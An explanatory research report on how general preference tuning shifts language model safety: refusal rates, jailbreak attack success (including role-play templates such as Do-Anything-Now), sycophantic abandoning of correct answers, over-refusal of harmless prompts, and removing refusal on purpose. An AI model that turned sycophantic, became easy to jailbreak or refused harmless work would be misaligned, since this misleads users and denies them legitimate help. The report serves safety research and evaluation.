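# Safety side effects of preference tuning that was not aimed at safety

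## What preference tuning is and how its effects on safety are measured

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to favour answers like it. Usually they want a model that is more helpful, more accurate or more pleasant to talk to. The same tuning can also change how often the model refuses harmful requests, how easily a user can trick it out of refusing, and how much real help it gives when it doesn't refuse. If nobody designed the tuning to produce such a change, the change is a side effect, or spillover. For example, Ai2 (2026), the non-profit laboratory behind the Olmo family of open models, found that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers report no loss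 of safety, or even a gain. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the pairs contained and how each team measured safety.

### The order of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before they apply preference tuning. Many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to a maths problem.

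*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for one family of models: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages on curated and very long documents, then SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the first three stages took about 47 days and the last three about nine. Ai2 released the model as it stood after each stage, so anyone can compare the model just before preference tuning with the model just after it. That comparison is the cleanest way to see a side effect, which is why much of the recent evidence comes from Olmo.

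A preference pair has three parts: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", the chosen answer might be "About six minutes, then put it straight into cold water", and the rejected one "Boiling times vary, and eggs are a versatile food." In older datasets, people chose the better answer. Now models often choose, or the choice follows a rule of thumb. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference set for Olmo 3's chat model. In 125,000 pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen answer and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

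A pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred. The egg answers differ in directness and confidence as well as usefulness, and tuning can strengthen any of these.

### From pairs to a loss function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. After SFT, developers train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. They fit it so that the probability of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two numbers (the Bradley–Terry model). In the last phase the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

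$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards odd answers for which the reward model's scores are meaningless.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Turned around, that equation gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss that developers can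 minimise directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one (w for "winner", l for "loser").
- 𝒟 is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 the average over it.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* under the model in training, whose weights are θ.
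- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes straight from SFT.
- ρ(*y*) is the ratio of the two, π_θ(*y* | *x*) divided by π_ref(*y* | *x*). It is above 1 if training has made answer *y* likelier and below 1 if training has made it less likely.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets.

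At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693 for every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.626 if β is 0.1, and to 0.405 if β is 0.5. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model achieves the same reduction in loss, so the model ends up closer to where it began. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

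Two properties of this formula matter for side effects. First, it depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so the probability of the chosen answer can fall as long as that of the rejected answer falls faster (researchers call this likelihood displacement). Second, it includes only the prompts in the dataset, so if the pairs contain no harmful requests, no term in the loss measures what happens to refusals. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO has no explicit penalty for drifting and limits it only through π_ref.

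Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, offer a useful way to think about what does change. They treat the reward as a bundle of separate concepts, each with a score *c_i* for how strongly an answer expresses it, so that the tuned model is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The concepts may include helpfulness, but also bold type, flattery or a willingness to go along with a dubious premise. Tuning amplifies any of them that correlate with the "chosen" label. The decomposition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but often they aren't. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting habit during training, they usually suppressed related habits as well.

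### Four measures of safety

The simplest measure is **refusal of plain harmful requests**: the share of openly dangerous requests that the model refuses. The test prompts often come from AdvBench, a list of 520 such requests written by a language model. AdvBench is a crude test because it repeats topics. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that reliably refuses those requests earns nearly 5% of the total score from them alone.

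**Attack success rate (ASR)** under jailbreaks covers disguised requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that the model would refuse if asked plainly, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the rate for a harmful behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where *x_i* is one of *N* test prompts, *f*(*x_i*) the model's answer, and *c* a classifier that outputs 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. HarmBench itself tests how well models hold up against automated attacks across 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 400 are text only, including 100 that come with supporting context and 100 that ask for copyrighted material, and 110 involve images. Some papers also report ASR for undisguised prompts, and there it is roughly the plain refusal rate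 turned upside down. Figures from different papers rarely compare well. With the cruder string-matching scorers of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues could move ASR by up to 30% just by changing how many tokens the model was allowed to write. Before-and-after figures from a single set-up are much safer to read.

**Over-refusal** is the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. The paper counts full refusals separately from partial ones, in which the model objects but then answers. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused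 almost none of them, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested. Both sets of prompts are needed to interpret a refusal rate. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the unsafe prompts alone, and a lower refusal rate after preference tuning may mean either that the model has become careless or that it has got better at recognising harmless questions.

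A model can also decline to refuse and still be of no use to an attacker. **Harmful compliance as scored by a judge model** deals with this: a second language model reads each answer and rates how much real help it gives. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT for the purpose, with 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and the formula

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

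The StrongREJECT judge scores "refused" as 0 or 1 and gives the other two qualities one to five points, which are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A fluent but empty answer scores zero, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for a jailbreak that translated requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. On 1,361 answers that people had rated, a scorer that only searched for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by about 0.01 on average.

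Tuning for helpfulness tends to make answers more specific and convincing, which under this formula could raise the harm score even if the model refused as often as before.

These benchmarks also overlap. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours partly on AdvBench, and about a tenth of StrongREJECT's prompts come from AdvBench, so agreement between the benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

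### What a single measure can miss

In a hypothetical example, a team tests a model on 100 plain harmful requests, and it refuses 96 both before and after preference tuning, so this test shows no change in safety. When the team wraps the same requests in a jailbreak, the model gives a harmful answer to 10 of them before tuning and 20 after. ASR has risen from 10% to 20%, which means an attacker's chance of success has doubled, sampling error aside. The plain test could not detect this because blatant requests are the easiest to refuse, and a model can lose much of its resistance before it starts to fail on them.

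Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, measured how DPO changed compliance with harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Their *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares the versions from just before and just after DPO, using 100 sampled answers to each of 120 harmful prompts from real chat logs. Both versions refused the unaltered requests, but the version after DPO complied much more often when the requests were slightly altered.

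### Three degrees of "not aimed at safety"

Researchers use "general" or "benign" for preference data of very different kinds, and what a side effect means depends on which kind produced it.

Some preference pairs are *safety-free*, meaning they contain no harmful requests or refusals, only content such as recipes or algebra. Any change in safety must then come from something less direct than the content. The clearest demonstration of such a change concerns sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yet only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn, and a scan found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model giving in. The increase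 seems to have come from the contrast between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. Training on only the pairs from the large and small Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%. The experiment doesn't settle whether refusal can shift in the same way.

Other datasets are *mixed*, meaning that they are general but include some pairs about safety. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) study the effects of "general-purpose" preference data using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their example pair is about the best time of day to steal from a convenience store. The chosen answer avoids the question, and the rejected one recommends stealing at night. Olmo 3's preference set is also mixed. Ettinger and colleagues count roughly 26,700 prompts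 from three safety collections, around a tenth of the total. Sometimes the safety content is in the rejected answers. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tuned models on harmless tasks such as school maths and legal reasoning, but for DPO they included unsafe answers among the rejected ones.

In the last kind of pair, *compliance-rewarding*, the chosen answer helps with something the model used to refuse, and the rejected answer refuses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets, including votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. In the LMArena data, refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, with length held constant. The opposite pattern appeared in HH-RLHF, which also records human preferences: engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered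 the win rate by 14 points. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example from Olmo 3's data in which the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer, and the chosen answer plays along. If a model trained on many such pairs becomes more compliant, the pairs are the likely cause, even though the developers never wanted that result.

One dataset can contain more than one kind of pair. Xiao and Aranguri found that some of the pairs used to train OLMo 2 rewarded compliance and others rewarded refusal. The label also depends on the behaviour being studied. Olmo 3's preference set, for example, appears to contain no overt sycophantic agreement, but it does contain refusals. This report therefore places each study discussed below on this scale. Many datasets called "general" are mixed, and a change in safety after training on one of them may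 come from its few thousand safety pairs rather than from tuning for helpfulness.

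## The view that general preference tuning weakens safety

On this view, models learn to refuse from examples, and developers have to maintain that behavior. Later training for helpfulness weakens it because nothing in that training reinforces refusal. This can happen even if no one rewards a harmful answer, since the DPO loss covers only the kinds of request that appear in the preference pairs. Helpfulness also conflicts with refusal on harmful requests, because the most helpful reply to someone who wants a phishing email is a convincing phishing email. A developer who accepts this argument expects every round of general tuning to reduce safety somewhat, and tests to find out how much.

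### Early evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that already refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. To imitate a customer who wants a more useful model and means no harm, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions with answers. Both models became less safe. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety fell unevenly across categories of harm, which they took as a hint that the original safety data had covered some categories better than others. They also found that careless training settings could cause unintended safety failures.

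Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that several popular models, trained to follow instructions with an emphasis on helpfulness alone, were highly unsafe. They then added safety demonstrations to the data for fine-tuning LLaMA. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, were enough to make the model substantially safer, and it did about as well as before on standard capability benchmarks. With too many safety examples, it began to over-refuse.

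*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. Ai2 built the Tulu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released all the training data. The SFT data contained about 939,000 prompts, of which roughly 111,000 concerned safety or other requests that the model should decline. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety datasets, its average safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills changed little. By contrast, safety rose to 95.2 when they left out WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. It also rose without the maths data (93.5) and without a set of synthetic prompts for specific skills (93.9), though changes that small could be noise. The model therefore learned to refuse mostly from data included for that purpose, and ordinary chat data seems to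 have slightly weakened its effect.

All of this evidence concerns SFT and may not apply to preference tuning. SFT raises the probability of the example answers and has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. DPO's reference model should limit drift, but DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, which SFT doesn't do. These differences could improve or weaken safety, which is partly why Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training objectives. The view that general preference tuning weakens safety therefore needs evidence from preference tuning itself.

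### What DPO did to Tülu 3

The best evidence of that kind is in an appendix to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main argument is that a model can learn from pairs of answers that are no better than its own, provided that one is clearly better than the other. Geng and colleagues took the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT and built three preference datasets for it. In each, a small model wrote every chosen answer and a still smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. For comparison, they tested the DPO model that Ai2 had trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the better answers from those written by a pool of much stronger models. All the datasets used the same prompts, apart from about 6,000 duplicates that Geng and colleagues removed.

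They then ran six safety tests, on which higher scores are better, and averaged them in two groups. The refusal group consists of XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The jailbreak group has three tests:

- Do-Anything-Now wraps harmful requests in role-play templates that users once passed around to unlock ChatGPT.
- JailbreakTrigger draws on 13 attack methods.
- WildJailbreak consists mostly of adversarial harmful prompts, plus some harmless ones written in the same style.

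The table lists the results alongside two other quantities from the paper. The "teacher gap" is the jailbreak resistance of the model that wrote the chosen answers minus that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The last column gives the gain in average score on 11 capability benchmarks.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Change in jailbreak resistance | Teacher gap | Capability gain |
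|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | −0.9 | +4.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | −8.1 | +6.1 | +3.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | −11.0 | many models | +5.8 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −15.4 | −13.5 | +6.2 |

On the original data, average refusal fell by 0.6 points, which most developers would ignore. Jailbreak resistance fell by 11 points, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 9.9% to 20.9%. Most of that drop came from Do-Anything-Now, an old and well-known attack. The score on it fell from 87.7 to 68.7, so the attack succeeded nearly one time in three, up from about one in eight.

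The steady refusal average slightly overstates how well the tuned model refuses harmful requests, because XSTest also gives credit for answering harmless questions. The XSTest score rose from 90.7 to 92.9, as the model got better in some cases at telling harmless questions from harmful ones. The score on HarmBench, which contains only requests the model should refuse, fell from 98.8 to 95.3.

Geng and colleagues describe the loss as slight. It averages 5.9 points across all six tests for the original data, and none of the four datasets raised the average score.

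### Looking for the cause

Geng and colleagues offer one explanation for the worst result. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so a student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers learns to be easier to jailbreak too. The gap between the two Qwen models (−13.5) is close to the student's change (−15.4). The figures are also close on Do-Anything-Now (−28.7 and −25.4) and JailbreakTrigger (−14.2 and −13.0).

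This account fails on the other pairs, though. Llama 3B is 6.1 points harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, so the student should have improved, but it lost 8.1 points. Qwen 1.5B is also more resistant than Qwen 0.5B, and that student lost 0.9 points. Across the three jailbreak tests and three pairs of teachers, the student moved in the predicted direction in four of nine cases, about what guessing would give. The absolute safety of the chosen answers doesn't explain the pattern either. Llama 3B was the most resistant of the three models that wrote chosen answers, but its student did much worse than the one trained on Qwen 1.5B's answers.

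Geng and colleagues suspect that the losses in general come from the prompts, which all four datasets share. They reason that if the prompts don't bring out a difference in safety between two answers, the student has nothing to learn from. The Tülu 3 preference data does contain safety prompts, so a complete lack of them can't be the explanation. Lambert and colleagues list about 425,000 prompts for DPO across model sizes, and 63,695 of them (15%) come from three safety collections. That count is shaky, since they give the same figure, 26,356, for two of the safety collections and a maths dataset, and they trained the 8B model on only 271,409 pairs. About 116,000 of those pairs reuse prompts from the SFT data, in which 12% of prompts concern safety. If the reused prompts were a proportional sample, the safety share of the 8B preference data would be near 5%, plus any harmful requests among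 the general chats. By either estimate, the data is mixed in the sense used above.

So the model did see safety prompts during DPO, and what it learned from them depends on which answers the pairs favored. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, and the answer with the highest mean became the chosen one. A judge that took those four criteria literally would mark down a refusal on at least two of them. GPT-4o probably didn't always do so, because some of the OLMo 2 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri examined rewarded refusal, and those pairs came from a nearly identical process. The choice of GPT-4o over another judge is also unlikely to have weakened safety. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models' safety scores all fell between 61.6 and 62.8.

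The missing criterion can't fully explain the drop in resistance, because no judge labeled the Llama pairs. Their labels came from model size alone, and resistance still fell by 8 points even though the larger model was the safer one.

Another pattern in the same results fits the erosion view better. The more a dataset improved the model's capabilities, the more jailbreak resistance the model lost. The table lists the four datasets in this order, and they rank the same way on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers in open-ended chat. Four items fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and nobody predicted this order in advance, so the pattern is only tentative evidence. If it held up, it could mean that willingness to follow instructions helps make a model both more useful and easier to trick. It could also be that some datasets simply moved the model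 further from where it started, which changed all of these scores more.

### Whether the drop recurs in other models

The drop in a single 8B model could be a fluke, but Ai2's stage-by-stage scores let us check whether it also occurs in other models. The 8B row below and the result for the original Tülu 3 data above come from the same released model, so they count as one result. The Olmo 3 figures are from Ettinger and colleagues. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models answer directly.

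| Model | Safety after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The larger Tülu 3 model had nearly the same result as the smaller one. Its score on Do-Anything-Now fell from 93.7 to 69.0 during DPO, so failures rose from about 6% to 31% despite the model's larger size. Its XSTest score rose by nearly four points, and its WildGuardTest score didn't change.

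Of the four Olmo 3 models, only the 32B Instruct model shows a clear drop, of 3.2 points. The 7B Instruct and 32B Think models stayed level, and the 7B Think model gained about two points. Across all six rows, the three models that fell are the three that scored above 92 after SFT, and a model at 94 can fall further than one at 65. Reinforcement learning can also move the score more than DPO did. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, on prompts about maths, code, instruction-following and general chat, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

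In Ai2's own numbers, the drop at the DPO stage is common but far from universal. Olmo 3's results are less favorable in an outside audit, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026). The audit gave the 7B models 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench, both public benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each final answer gave real help. In this table, higher numbers are worse.

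| Olmo 3 7B: unsafe answers (%) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, AILuminate | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Think, AILuminate | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |

Unsafe answers increased at the DPO stage in all four comparisons. If each prompt is treated as an independent draw, the increases on AILuminate are about four standard errors for the Instruct model and three for the Think model, too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. The increases on SORRY-Bench are under two standard errors each. With SORRY-Bench's own scoring model, which flags many more answers as harmful, the increases on the same prompts were larger, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think.

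Ai2's scores for the same two models held steady or rose, which may be because the two teams measured different things. Latif and colleagues counted only harmful help with harmful requests. Ai2's test suite for Olmo 3 grew out of the OLMo 2 suite, which had adopted the Tülu 3 safety average, and that average also gives credit for answering harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model that becomes more willing to answer prompts of all kinds can gain on those prompts what it loses on harmful ones.

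A model can lose some safety during DPO and still be relatively safe. The Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39% of the SORRY-Bench prompts. SFT brought the Instruct model down to 3%, and DPO reversed 2.3 points of that 36-point improvement. Tülu 3 also stayed well ahead of its rivals after its safety score fell. The finished 8B model scored 85.5 on safety, against 75.2 for Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

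Olmo 3's Think models also test the teacher-gap explanation. In their preference data, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, and 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts came from safety collections. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the 0.6B model gave unsafe answers to 53% of prompts when it reasoned first, and the 8B model to 20%. They didn't test the 32B model, but it scores about the same as the 8B on Ai2's safety average. A student that inherited this gap should have become much safer. The 7B Think model improved only slightly in Ai2's tests and got worse in the outside audit.

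All six models come from one laboratory, whose recipes share many prompts and the same three safety collections, so the rows of the first table are not six independent trials. They do suggest that a loss in safety can reach release because developers pick the best overall score, even if no one wants a less safe model. Lambert and colleagues chose the preference data that gave the best average over their development tests, with attention to a few target skills, and safety was one of twelve scores in that average. For the 8B model, the 5.9-point fall in safety lowered the average by half a point, while the 21-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 raised it by 1.8. For the next family of models, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 used an average that left out safety to compare learning rates for DPO.

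### The reply that a little safety data repairs the damage

Some critics of the erosion view dispute that preference tuning weakens safety, citing, among other things, safety training that persisted in agents. Others accept that safety is lost but say that restoring it takes little data. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples, and newer work has used fewer. Latif and colleagues took VibeThinker-3B, a small model heavily tuned for reasoning by its developers, and trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Their method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores how each copy handles the prompts, and shifts the weights towards the better copies. Unsafe output fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model kept most of its skill at maths. They also cite a project in which 1,000 curated examples of reasoning about safety raised the average safety rate of a 7B reasoning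 model from 45.4% to 93.3%.

The VibeThinker result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same judge model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and the team had already tested earlier runs on the same 200 test prompts. None of these studies repaired a safety loss caused by preference tuning. Still, they make it hard to argue that general tuning permanently destroys safety.

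However, the reply is a weak defence of general tuning because it is consistent with most of the erosion view. That view holds that safety declines *unless* someone maintains it, and a repair is maintenance. A repair works only if the developer knows that there is something to fix, and a plain refusal test would have shown almost nothing wrong with Tülu 3. Whoever does the tuning must also choose to make the repair. Qi and colleagues were worried about customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and customers who aren't thinking about safety have no reason to add safety examples.

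A small amount of safety data may also protect against little beyond the kinds of prompts it contains. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers changed the safety data in the SFT stage but not the DPO stage, and compared which jailbreak prompts succeeded before and after. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, the same prompts tended to succeed with either set of safety data (a correlation of 0.82). On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the correlation was only 0.39, compared with 0.85 for models that shared safety data. The removed data included training prompts from WildJailbreak, so the change almost entirely affected the kind of prompt that data had covered.

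Tülu 3's losses fit this. Its safety data came partly from the WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak collections, and during DPO the 8B model lost 0.3 points on WildGuardTest and 5.6 on WildJailbreak's test prompts. It lost more on two tests from other sources, 8.8 points on JailbreakTrigger and 18.6 on Do-Anything-Now. The 70B model's losses follow the same order, with a loss of almost 25 points on Do-Anything-Now.

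Tülu 3 is also a problem for the reply, because it had far more than a little safety data. Ai2 trained the model on about 111,000 safety examples during SFT and then included thousands more safety prompts in the preference data, but jailbreak resistance still fell by 11 points. Including many safety prompts evidently wasn't enough to prevent the loss. A developer who relies on this kind of repair has to either make sure that the chosen answers to those prompts are the safe ones or add the safety data after the general tuning, and then test the model with jailbreaks that the data didn't cover.

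## The view that safety survives general preference tuning, and sometimes improves

The loss functions behind preference tuning also support an optimistic reading. If no pair sets a refusal against a compliant answer, nothing in the training directly rewards compliance with harmful requests, and the reference model should keep the rest of the model's behavior roughly unchanged. On this view, models lose their safety when the data rewards compliance, as the LMArena votes do, and a developer who excludes such pairs should see little loss of safety. People mostly prefer answers that are true and polite, so tuning on their choices may even make a model more truthful and less abusive as a side effect. The jailbreak losses in Tülu 3 would then point to a problem with that data and would be weak evidence about tuning in general.

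### Early results from RLHF

The hope that general preference tuning would also improve safety goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked model outputs to train a reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted stories, rewrites, ideas and answers to questions.

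The clearest gain was in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only information from the input, 21% of its answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

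The results for toxicity are less clear. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt also asked for a respectful answer. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model seems to have simply become better at doing what the prompt requested. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they follow instructions in most cases, even if doing so could cause harm.

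It's also doubtful how far these were side effects. The contractors considered truthfulness and toxic language when judging answers, so the data was mixed in the sense used above. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and reversed the priority only for the final evaluation, so some of the comparisons may have rewarded compliance. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the gap includes the effect of SFT. The SFT-only model was the least toxic in the toxicity test, though its answers may just have been short or degenerate. On this evidence, the preference stage itself did not reduce toxicity.

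*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked models for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful answer. The team then ran RLHF on the helpfulness data alone or on both sets. The helpfulness-only models were "far easier to red-team", meaning that people could provoke harmful output with much less effort. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeats the finding that the model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless.

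That comparison is weaker evidence of erosion than it seems, because the other model had been trained for harmlessness. The helpfulness-only model would have done worse even if tuning for helpfulness had not changed its safety.

Another result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Bai and colleagues trained preference models (their term for reward models) on helpfulness comparisons alone and checked how often these models picked the less harmful answer in the harmlessness comparisons. They did so much less than half the time, which is the rate expected if helpfulness data carried no information about harm. A reward model of this kind systematically gives the harmful answer the higher score, and RLHF will push a language model towards that answer whenever a harmful prompt comes up in training. Training can therefore reward harm even if nobody collected harmful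 examples.

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved the problem, and more easily in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. RLHF on the mixed data also improved TruthfulQA scores in large models, and the effect grew with size. Bai and colleagues had told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, which presumably contributed. Li and colleagues report a gain in machine ethics from general-purpose preference data, which came from the same mixed collection.

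### What it takes to remove refusal

In 2026, researchers in two training programs, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied helpful-only models and found that removing refusal on purpose was neither easy nor clean. It should have been both if general tuning removed refusal by itself. The researchers tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two models based on Alibaba's Qwen, then trained several of their own.

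Their controls matter most here. To check whether fine-tuning itself was causing the problems, they replaced the data that rewarded compliance with the same amount of benign data. Harmful compliance stayed low, and they saw no egregious misalignment.

They also tuned some base models, which had only been pretrained, on benign maths alone. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics too, and some of them often refused harmful requests, although the maths data contained no refusals. This undercuts the erosion view's premise that a model refuses only because developers showed it how. Pretraining data now includes a lot of text by and about AI assistants, and a base model could plausibly learn to refuse from it.

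That finding holds only in some cases. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tuned five older base models on 12,000 reasoning examples with no added safety data, then tested them on AdvBench's harmful requests. The share of safe answers ranged from 67% for the smallest model, a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, to 17% for the largest, Llama 3 8B. When the training examples came from the Tulu 3 SFT mixture instead, the same models gave safe answers at least 99% of the time, but that mixture contains plenty of safety data. For the older models, at least, refusal seems to have depended on safety examples in the training data.

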